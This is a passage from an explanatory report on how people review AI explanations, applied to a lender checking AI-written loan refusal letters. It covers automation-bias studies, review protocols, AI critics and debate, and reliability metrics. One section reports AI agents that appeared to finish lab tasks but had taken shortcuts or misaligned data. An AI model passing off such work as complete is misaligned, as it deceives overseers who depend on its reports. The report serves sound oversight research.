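| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The results only weakly support the abstract's claim that traces and post-hoc explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the two apart. With the trace, people accepted many more right answers than they did with no explanation, and about as many wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong as well as the group that saw arguments for and against. Only the one-sided rationale increased the acceptance of wrong answers, and by only 3.8 percentage points.

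The last column of the table shows what Palod and colleagues call false trust. They write that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased it, but it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer given without an explanation.

The samples are also small. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so the margin of error is roughly 10 points, and probably more because each participant made four of those judgements. The differences between groups in how often they accepted wrong answers, including the apparent benefit of seeing both sides, are all too small to rule out chance. The safest conclusion is that people accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

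The study gives better evidence that people mistake a satisfying explanation for a sound one. Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided rationale helpful 83% of the time and the trace only 56.5%, even though a different model had written the rationale afterwards. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted more of the answers (86.7%, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful) but judged fewer correctly (55.8%, compared with 66.7%).

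An explanation may even make people who already know the answer worse at judging the AI's answer. Participants who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 63.6% of the time with a trace. The subgroups were small and participants rated their own knowledge, so the difference is only suggestive.

Lay people become more cautious when they see an AI system fail more often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively.

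If they expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They therefore adjusted in the right direction but too little, and undervalued the best version of the tool the most. Some may have disliked the risk or doubted that they could write good instructions for the tool. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

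### Studies of experts

In Lane and colleagues' field experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, lists 72 experts and 156 community screeners working with MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovation. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw its recommendations and others saw the recommendations with written rationales.

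Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to reach the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejecting an idea. The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not lead to better decisions than recommendations alone. Both AI groups outperformed people working alone, so following the AI was often right. But some evidence suggested that the rationales led evaluators to reject more high-potential, unconventional ideas. A conference version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), found that rationales swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise.

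People may also defer more when the AI is harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts reviewed student work that already had a wrong mark, labelled as either an AI's or a person's. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026). The mark was always 5 out of 10, but the work deserved either 8 or 2, and a checklist showed which parts of the student's answer were correct.

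When the mark was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' final mark and the right one was 22% larger if the original mark was labelled as coming from an AI. The label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. Suppose the student deserved an 8, and teachers who thought a colleague had given the 5 raised it to 7 on average. With a 22% larger gap, teachers who thought the 5 came from an AI would raise it to 6.78 on average. That difference is small for one piece of work, but it could matter to a student close to a pass mark.

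Teachers seem to have taken severity as a sign of rigour. In the harsh case, their ratings of the AI's ability and responsibility statistically accounted for more than half of the effect. Teachers generally rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. The effect was strongest among younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, so neither distrust of AI nor familiarity with technology seems to protect much against it.

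This result fits poorly with the cost-benefit theory, because the label changed what teachers did even though the checklist made the mark easy to check, and equally so under both labels. It is also a bad sign for lenders, because a wrongful refusal is a harsh error. However, the teachers saw a mark without a rationale, so the experiment does not show whether a written reason would have made them more or less critical.

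*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports an experiment with 28 pathology experts in which wrong AI advice overturned an initially correct judgement in 7% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the advice was right, so it is not directly comparable with the rate of about half in Palod and colleagues' study. If the advice had been wrong in a quarter of cases, for instance, 7% of all cases would be 28% of those with wrong advice. The figure also leaves out cases where the expert was wrong to begin with and the AI made the same mistake.

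*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also tested pathology experts, and examined what affected their reliance on AI. The experts worked on images with and without AI support, with a time limit for half of the images. They relied on the AI more under time pressure and when they were more confident in the decisions they had made with its help. A reviewer's confidence in an approval is therefore poor evidence that she checked what she approved. Professional experience seemed to reduce reliance.

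Unlike the studies of teachers and pathologists, a study from Seoul National University Hospital shows how a good rationale affects experts. As AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes, Song and colleagues had ten readers diagnose 100 chest-imaging cases with help from a language model. When the rationale was better, the readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but also accepted more incorrect ones, with an odds ratio of 1.71. At that ratio, a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of the incorrect suggestions would accept about 42%.

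In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed a chest-wall mass as a synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and gave a persuasive rationale. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. Expertise helped, with an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the same 30% to about 19%. Ten readers is a very small sample, but the result suggests that making explanations better written has a drawback when the answers are sometimes wrong.

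### When explanations helped experts

The main evidence in favour of explanations also comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports a study in which 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

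The radiologists with step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than the group with the bare diagnosis and 9.7 points higher than the group with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot and correct the AI's errors. The figures for how often the radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support this. The ranges in the table cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

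| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations rejected far more wrong diagnoses than those given the list, but no more than those given only the diagnosis. They did better overall than the diagnosis-only group, apparently because they followed more of the right diagnoses and because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it had to reason in steps. When the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. The researchers point out that this also discards the cases where the advice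 made the most difference. In another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's errors, step-by-step explanations still did better. They may well help, but the evidence that they help radiologists catch errors is weak.

The list of five may have done so badly because it looked complete. Spitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see several named options stop thinking of others. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers less often when shown both sides. The two results are compatible because an argument against an answer gives people a reason to doubt it, while a ranked list mostly supports its first item.

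In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. This is reasonable for radiologists, whose job is to diagnose the patient. But a hospital that treated their agreement as approval of the explanation would have approved 94.0% of the faulty explanations that came with correct diagnoses.

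Experts also reject correct advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists in the experiment. Radiologists who saw its diagnosis without an explanation rejected 10% to 19% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 6% to 9% in the step-by-step group. In one of Song and colleagues' cases, three of five readers first misdiagnosed a fungal lung infection, but all five diagnosed it correctly after reading the model's well-argued suggestion. A reviewer trained only to resist persuasive text might have kept the wrong diagnosis.

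The broader evidence on explanations is also more favourable than the experiments on deference. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved people's performance overall, though the effect seemed to vary with the task, the type of explanation and the user's expertise. They also cite experiments in which experts did better at finding manufacturing defects and reading medical images when a program highlighted the relevant parts of the image. The highlighting shows people where to look, as the path drawn on the maze does.

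### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose an explanation makes people accept 90% of right answers instead of 80%, and 60% of wrong answers instead of 50%. It has only made them more willing to accept everything. Suppose also that anyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one, and anyone who rejects a right answer gets it wrong. The effect on their decisions depends on how often the AI is right:

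| AI's answers that are right | Correct decisions without the explanation | Correct decisions with it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% | 56% | 50% |

The same persuasive text appears to help reviewers when the AI system is good, make no difference when it is mediocre and do harm when it is bad. GPT-4 was right in most of the radiology cases, so anything that made radiologists follow it more would have raised their accuracy. In Palod and colleagues' study, half of the answers were wrong. An organisation choosing a diagnostic aid may care most about overall accuracy, but someone hired to stop wrong explanations needs to know how many of them reviewers accept.

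The results also depend on whether people had anything to check the AI's output against.

| Study | Participants | What they could check against | Result for wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Lay people | The maze | 0% accepted when the path changed colour at the error |
| Palod and colleagues | Lay people | Almost nothing | 47–58% accepted |
| Goulas and colleagues | Teachers | A checklist of correct parts | Gap 22% larger for a harsh mark labelled as AI-made |
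| *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* | Pathologists | The tissue image and their own earlier judgement | A correct judgement overturned in 7% of cases |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | The case description and scans | 25–31% followed with a bare diagnosis or step-by-step explanation, 63–80% with a list |

The radiologists could compare each diagnosis with the scan, while the high-school graduates had only the text. A loan reviewer is more like the radiologists if she has the full list of contributions and can rerun the model. If she sees only the letter, she is closer to the high-school graduates, however long she has worked in lending. The teachers' results show that people can still defer when they have something to check against, but without it they have little to judge by except the writing.

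Expertise also explains part of the difference. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Experience also helped the pathologists and the chest-imaging readers, but they were experts in the subject of the decision. A radiologist has seen thousands of scans and found out for many of them whether her diagnosis was right. A loan officer rarely finds out whether the reasons in a letter were the model's real reasons, so years of reading letters may not make the officer better at spotting false reasons.

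The review budget was based on reviewers catching 70% of the wrong explanations they read. The radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis or a step-by-step explanation rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses, but they could also see the scans. The high-school graduates rejected only 42% to 53% of the wrong answers. If the lender's reviewers caught half of the 240 wrong letters that reach them each month, they would stop 120 instead of 168, and 280 wrong letters would go out.

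## Organising the review so that reviewers judge for themselves

If a lender's reviewers catch only half of the wrong letters they read, the lender can change what information they see and in what order, how many of them read each letter, and the conditions they work in. Most of these changes leave reviewers less time to read other letters, so each has to improve their judgement enough to make up for that.

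### Judging first

Reviewers can record their own view before they see the AI's text. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this as one of three cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgements and make people think. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI suggested replacements with reasons, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after either giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

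When the AI had the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the three forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who had no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so the forcing designs prevented only part of the loss in accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for interrupting people in some way than for having them judge first.

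Overall accuracy at finding the ingredient hardly changed (56% and 57%). Because the AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%. People rejected more bad suggestions, but apparently also more good ones.

An opinion recorded in advance also helps only if the person keeps it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, the students least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, and the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. A reviewer who writes down a guess will probably abandon it when a fluent letter contradicts it.

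She therefore needs good evidence of how the model reached its decision. She should use the contributions and the reruns to list the inputs that the letter has to name. For the applicant who scored 520, that list would include the postcode, and she would see at once that the letter left it out. If she instead read the loan file and listed why she would have refused the applicant, the reasons would be plausible, and a letter that matched them would look right even if the model had used others.

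If this raises the time per letter from 6 minutes to 7.5, reviewers could read 1,200 letters in 150 hours instead of 1,500. If the wrong letters were evenly distributed among the 1,500, reviewers would see 192 of them instead of 240, and would have to catch 62.5% instead of 50% to stop the same 120. The percentage they actually need to catch should be lower, because the 300 letters they skip are the ones the risk score ranks as least likely to be wrong.

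A reviewer can also answer a set question before she decides. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such questions on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a writing task. One asked what the plan assumed, and the other asked how the result would change if a step were different. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both questions may have been no help or even harmful. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a lender should not choose questions by which ones reviewers like.

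Reviewers of a refusal letter could likewise be asked what assumptions the letter rests on. This could draw their attention to the implied claim that its stated reasons actually decided the case. On this evidence, one well-chosen question uses the reviewer's time better than a long checklist.

### Showing the evidence

The lender can also show the reviewer the source evidence, either beside the AI's rationale or instead of it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim, with a percentage for its certainty, and half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window, then chose between using the AI's verdict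 and doing more research.

| Shown with the verdict | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Participants who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty figure only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether right or wrong, but many of those who had an explanation read less of the evidence. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the evidence one click away in the same window seems to make people much more likely to open it.

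Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have access to the evidence. Their results fit that conclusion, but every group had access, so the experiment cannot show how much difference it made. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) offers some support, citing a study in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources made people more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. An explanation can also point to the evidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%.

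For a loan letter, the reviewer's screen should show the model's inputs, contributions and reruns beside the payslips and the credit file. The reviewer should also be wary of exact-looking numbers. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A SHAP contribution of −30 looks just as authoritative, but subtracting it gave the wrong outcome for the applicant's short residence. Building the screen is a one-time cost, and it adds little reading time.

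### Showing how sure the AI is

A confidence figure is easier to display than evidence and quicker to read. Cohen and colleagues compared confidence figures with written explanations in two further experiments, with 20 students in each group. One experiment used visual puzzles and the other logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. An error counted as corrected only if the participant rejected the AI's answer and chose the right one.

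| | Visual puzzles: right answers followed | Visual puzzles: errors corrected | Logic questions: right answers followed | Logic questions: errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability for each possible answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In the visual puzzles, people corrected more than twice as many errors when answers came with probabilities rather than explanations. But in the August 2026 revision of the paper, the difference across all the conditions was not statistically significant (p = .055), so the conclusion is softer. The two groups may also have faced different kinds of error, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers with explanations, while a network trained on such puzzles supplied the answers with probabilities.

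On the logic questions, Cohen and colleagues found the reverse. The group shown explanations had the highest accuracy, 72.5%, and was the only one to beat the AI's own 60%. The model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor warning of error. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrected errors as for accuracy, so one of the two may be a mistake, but the lead in accuracy is large. An explanation of a logic question sets out an argument that the reader can check against the text, whereas a visual pattern is hard to explain in words. This fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues that explanations help when they make checking easier.

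A confidence figure also helps only if the reviewer does better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people rightly accepted more high-confidence recommendations than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, however, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. In another study it describes, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

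A lender can use a risk score to rank letters and choose which ones reviewers read, but it seems safer to hide the score from reviewers until they have judged the letter. Seeing a low score could lead them to check the letter less carefully.

### A second independent reviewer

Researchers compiling systematic reviews of medical studies have long used two readers to screen thousands of abstracts for relevance, because missing one relevant study can change a conclusion. In *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit of a second reader in a randomised trial. They compared the 24,942 decisions that 280 participants made on 2,000 abstracts with two published reviews.

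Single reviewers missed 13.4% of the relevant studies, and pairs missed 2.5%. If two reviewers' mistakes were completely unrelated, both would miss 0.134 × 0.134 = 1.8% of the relevant studies, so the second reviewer's mistakes were close to independent of the first's. But pairs also wrongly kept more of the irrelevant abstracts, 31.3% compared with 20.8% for single reviewers.

The gain from a second reviewer varies a lot between projects. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews* cites an earlier review in which single screening missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. A second reviewer also adds a lot of time. According to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, single screening takes about 60% less time than dual screening. Reviewing a loan letter takes several times as long as screening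 an abstract, which *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* estimates at 0.9 minutes per reviewer.

Two people who read the same persuasive letter are more likely to make the same mistake than two people who read a neutral abstract. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of wrong letters and a second catches half of the rest, a further 15%. If the second reviewer instead read letters that nobody had checked, they would catch 70% of the wrong ones. A second reading is therefore worthwhile only if the letter's expected harm is nearly five times that of the next unread letter. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because they may simply repeat it, and the lender would then have paid for a second reading without getting an independent opinion.

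### AI critics and debate

Some reviewers lack the knowledge to check an explanation, even with the evidence in front of them. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One idea is to have an AI criticise the answer. Another is debate, in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides before a human judge. Researchers hope that spotting the better argument is easier than finding the answer.

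In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered hard two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could only chat with the model scored 69%. Those who also saw one argument for each side scored 73%, which was no better than accepting whatever the model said. Palod and colleagues likewise found that people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for both sides, but the difference could have been due to chance.

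In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They read GPT-4's answers and could research them online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them test its claims, but this guidance brought no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They may have looked mainly for confirmation, and any reviewer who reads the letter before the file risks doing the same.

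Recchia and colleagues stress that their results are weak evidence about stronger methods, such as debates over several rounds, and the models they used are old. They also suspect that an earlier success owed much to people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. That works while the model is usually right, but it provides no check on the model when people do not know the answer, which is when they most need one.

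A reviewer may add more by contributing what the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone. In the loan case, the reviewer knows more than the AI about local facts such as the new estate.

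An AI critic needs checking as well, because it may defer to its tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models look for security flaws in computer code, with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. In some cases the researchers planted a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and in others a false alarm that an existing check was missing. False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models searched for the check and found it.

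This resembles an error of omission by a human reviewer. A lender's AI critic that reads "sign check passed" at the top of a letter may not compare the signs itself. Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Having a model verify each note separately, then showing it which ones had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, while a second model's gain was smaller and not significant. The study covered only short pieces of code, but the precaution is easy enough to copy. The critic should receive the data without verdicts from earlier checks, or test those verdicts one at a time.

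### Whether more suspicion is enough

The main objection to all these measures is that they may make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this objection with 400 online participants, who answered LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Some saw the advice with a standing warning to verify it, some with the model's less certain words highlighted, and some as guidance that left them to work out the final answer.

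The measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected more good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Leaving out the answer helped people stick to their own correct answers in both tasks, but they took significantly longer. In some settings, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to rely on the advice than after a right one. Similarly, Buçinca and colleagues' participants did better when the suggestions were wrong, but no better overall.

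How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. A radiologist who rejects a correct diagnosis may harm the patient, whereas a reviewer who rejects a correct letter sends it to a colleague for another look. Of the 1,500 riskiest letters, 240 are wrong. If a measure makes reviewers reject 10 percentage points more of both right and wrong letters, they stop 24 more wrong letters and send back 126 more right ones. At 9 minutes each, the 150 extra rejections take 22.5 hours, or about 56 minutes per extra error stopped. The original reading took 75 minutes per error caught at a 50% catch rate, so even a measure that makes reviewers more suspicious of every letter could be worth the time.

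But that calculation assumes that the colleague can tell which of the 150 letters are wrong. If she has the same screen and the same six minutes, she faces the problem that the first reviewer failed to solve, and may approve wrong letters or change right ones. Suspicion is a useful reason to send a letter to someone with better evidence or more time. The lender should therefore record how many right and how many wrong letters each measure causes reviewers to reject.

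### Time, authority and incentives

These measures will do little for a reviewer who lacks the time to use them or the power to act on what she finds. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists gave AI agents ordinary tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a graph, and examined the results. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference.

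The scientists found these faults under good conditions. They had designed the tasks, set the criteria in advance and kept logs of what the agents did, and they could rerun a task. Passi and Singh conclude from this work that people overseeing a system must understand it, see what it does, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. A stop button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. They advise organisations to assign oversight "only with the time, training, authority, and domain expertise" required. Fieldwork can show how oversight fails, but it does not measure how many more faults people would find with, for example, twice the time.

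Time pressure made pathologists rely more on AI, so a lender should base its review quota on how long a proper check takes. Warren and colleagues' participants needed about 30 minutes for eight claims, including the instructions and a questionnaire, and still relied on more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Checking a letter with six claims is unlikely to take less time than checking one of their claims.

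Reviewers must also be free to reject letters in practice. If a reviewer must justify each rejection to a manager but can approve a letter with one click, approval becomes the easy choice. Asking for a short reason for either decision removes that difference. A reviewer who finds a fault that affects a whole class of letters should be able to stop them all.

Paying reviewers per letter rewards speed, and a bonus per rejection would encourage them to reject letters indiscriminately. In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, larger bonuses for right answers reduced over-reliance. A lender rarely knows which decisions were right, but it can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the letters and reward reviewers for catching them and for leaving correct letters alone.

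Training that only warns reviewers about automation bias is probably the weakest of these measures. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which interventions made while doctors were deciding improved accuracy more than teaching them about their biases. Reviewers will get more from practice in reading the contributions and choosing realistic values for a rerun, and from hearing which faulty letters their colleagues caught.

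### A protocol for one team

The lender in the review budget sends 10,000 letters a month and has 150 hours to review them. Suppose it has four reviewers who each give 37.5 hours. All the times and error rates below are invented, and a real team would need to use its own.

1. A program checks every letter against its table of contributions and reruns the model with typical values. It catches half of the 400 wrong letters, and a template replaces them.
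2. The reviewer sees the application, the model's inputs, the contributions and the reruns, but not the letter. She records which inputs the letter must name (2 minutes).
3. She opens the letter and compares each claim with the evidence in the same window (4 minutes).
4. She notes what the letter takes for granted, then accepts or rejects it with a reason. Only then does she see the objections of an AI critic, and she may change her decision (1.5 minutes).
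5. For the 80 letters with the highest expected harm, a colleague repeats steps 2 to 4 without seeing the first verdict. Either of them can stop the letter.
6. Another member of the team corrects each rejected letter or, if it was right after all, releases it.

Reviewing four letters at 7.5 minutes each takes half an hour, which is a sensible point for a break given the vigilance studies Bainbridge cited.

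| Work | Letters | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to formal requests for reasons | 200 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Riskiest of the other letters | 640 | 7.5 | 80 |
| Letters drawn at random | 80 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second independent reading | 80 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Correcting or releasing rejected letters | 100 | 9 | 15 |
| Training and discussion of disputed letters (2.5 hours per reviewer) | – | – | 10 |
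| **Total** | | | **150** |

The team reads 920 letters instead of 1,500. Suppose 85 of the 200 remaining wrong letters are among them. If single reviewers catch 70% and the second readings catch one or two more, the team stops about 61 wrong letters. A team that spent all its time reading 1,500 letters at six minutes each would see 120 wrong ones and, at a 50% catch rate, stop 60. It would have no hours left to correct them, and would read formal requests only if they ranked high.

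If the new procedure left the catch rate at 50%, it would stop only about 45, and the lender would do better to go back to reading more letters quickly. The lender should therefore measure the catch rate under both arrangements before committing to either.

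## Measuring whether the review catches errors

To compare two ways of reviewing letters, the lender has to know how many wrong letters its reviewers missed under each. Its ordinary records don't show this, because an approval looks the same whether the letter was sound or the reviewer missed a fault. The lender can measure it by giving reviewers some letters with errors planted in them and counting how many they approve, because the right verdict on those letters is already known.

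### A worked example

In this illustrative test, a reviewer reads 200 explanations. Someone has planted an error in 20 of them, and the other 180 are sound.

| | Wrong explanations | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 13 | 18 |
| Approved | 7 | 162 |
| Total | 20 | 180 |

The reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong explanations she rejects, is 13/20, or 65%. Her false-alarm rate, the share of sound explanations she rejects, is 18/180, or 10%. Her overall accuracy is (13 + 162)/200, or 87.5%. Someone who approved all 200 without reading them would be 90% accurate but would catch none of the 20 wrong explanations.

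Approval and override rates don't measure whether the reviewer catches errors either. She approves 169 of the 200 explanations (84.5%) and overrides the AI on the other 31 (15.5%). Someone who rejected 31 at random would have the same rates but catch only about three of the errors.

The sensitivity index d′ ("d prime") measures how well a reviewer tells wrong explanations from sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

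Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. It is 0.39 for 65% and −1.28 for 10%, so d′ = 0.39 + 1.28 = 1.67. A d′ of 0 would mean she rejected wrong and sound explanations at the same rate.

Suppose a more suspicious colleague rejects 16 of the wrong explanations and 37 of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 80%, but her d′ is 1.66, so she is no better than the first reviewer at telling wrong explanations from sound ones. The lender may still prefer her if missing an error is much worse than rechecking a sound letter. It should therefore report the hit rate and false-alarm rate alongside d′. Calculating d′ also assumes normal curves of equal width, and d′ has no finite value when either rate is 0% or 100%.

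With only 20 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval on the hit rate runs from about 43% to 82%. This is enough to show that the reviewer does better than someone rejecting 31 explanations at random, but not whether she catches the 70% assumed in the review budget or only half. Twenty errors are also too few to show much about which kinds she misses.

If she caught 65 of 100 seeded errors, the interval would narrow to about 55% to 74%. The lender would need about 93 seeded errors under each way of working to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%. Its four reviewers could share these errors, but it would need more of them if the reviewers differed a lot in skill.

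### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

In the protocol for the lender's team, each reviewer gives a verdict on a letter, sees an AI critic's objections and may then change the verdict. The lender needs to know whether reviewers change their verdicts when they should.

A reviewer who ends up agreeing with the critic may have held the same view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore record what a person decides before and after seeing the AI's advice, and leave out the cases where the two agreed from the start. They measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately, using formulas that *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

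Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) presents these alongside two simpler measures. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer.

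Suppose two reviewers each start with 175 right verdicts and 25 wrong ones, as in the worked example. The critic disagrees with each reviewer on 35 explanations, and it is right on 15 of these and wrong on 20.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 178/200 = 89% | 178/200 = 89% |
| Switch fraction | 13/35 = 37% | 13/35 = 37% |
| RAIR | 9/15 = 60% | 4/15 = 27% |
| RSR | 16/20 = 80% | 11/20 = 55% |
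| Right verdicts at the end | 180 | 170 |

The critic makes Reviewer A more accurate and Reviewer B less accurate, but the two reviewers have the same agreement and switch fractions. In 165 of the 178 cases where each reviewer agreed with the critic, the reviewer had already reached the same answer before seeing the critic's view.

A single score for appropriate reliance can also rise without people getting better at catching errors, which is what matters to a reviewer. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

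The two measures can move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that example-based explanations gave a higher RAIR than feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than no explanation. An average of the two measures could have shown little change.

Researchers have not settled on a standard way to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured it by what people did, and describe the measures as fragmented. Twenty of the studies used novices, so a lender has few published figures to compare with those for its trained staff.

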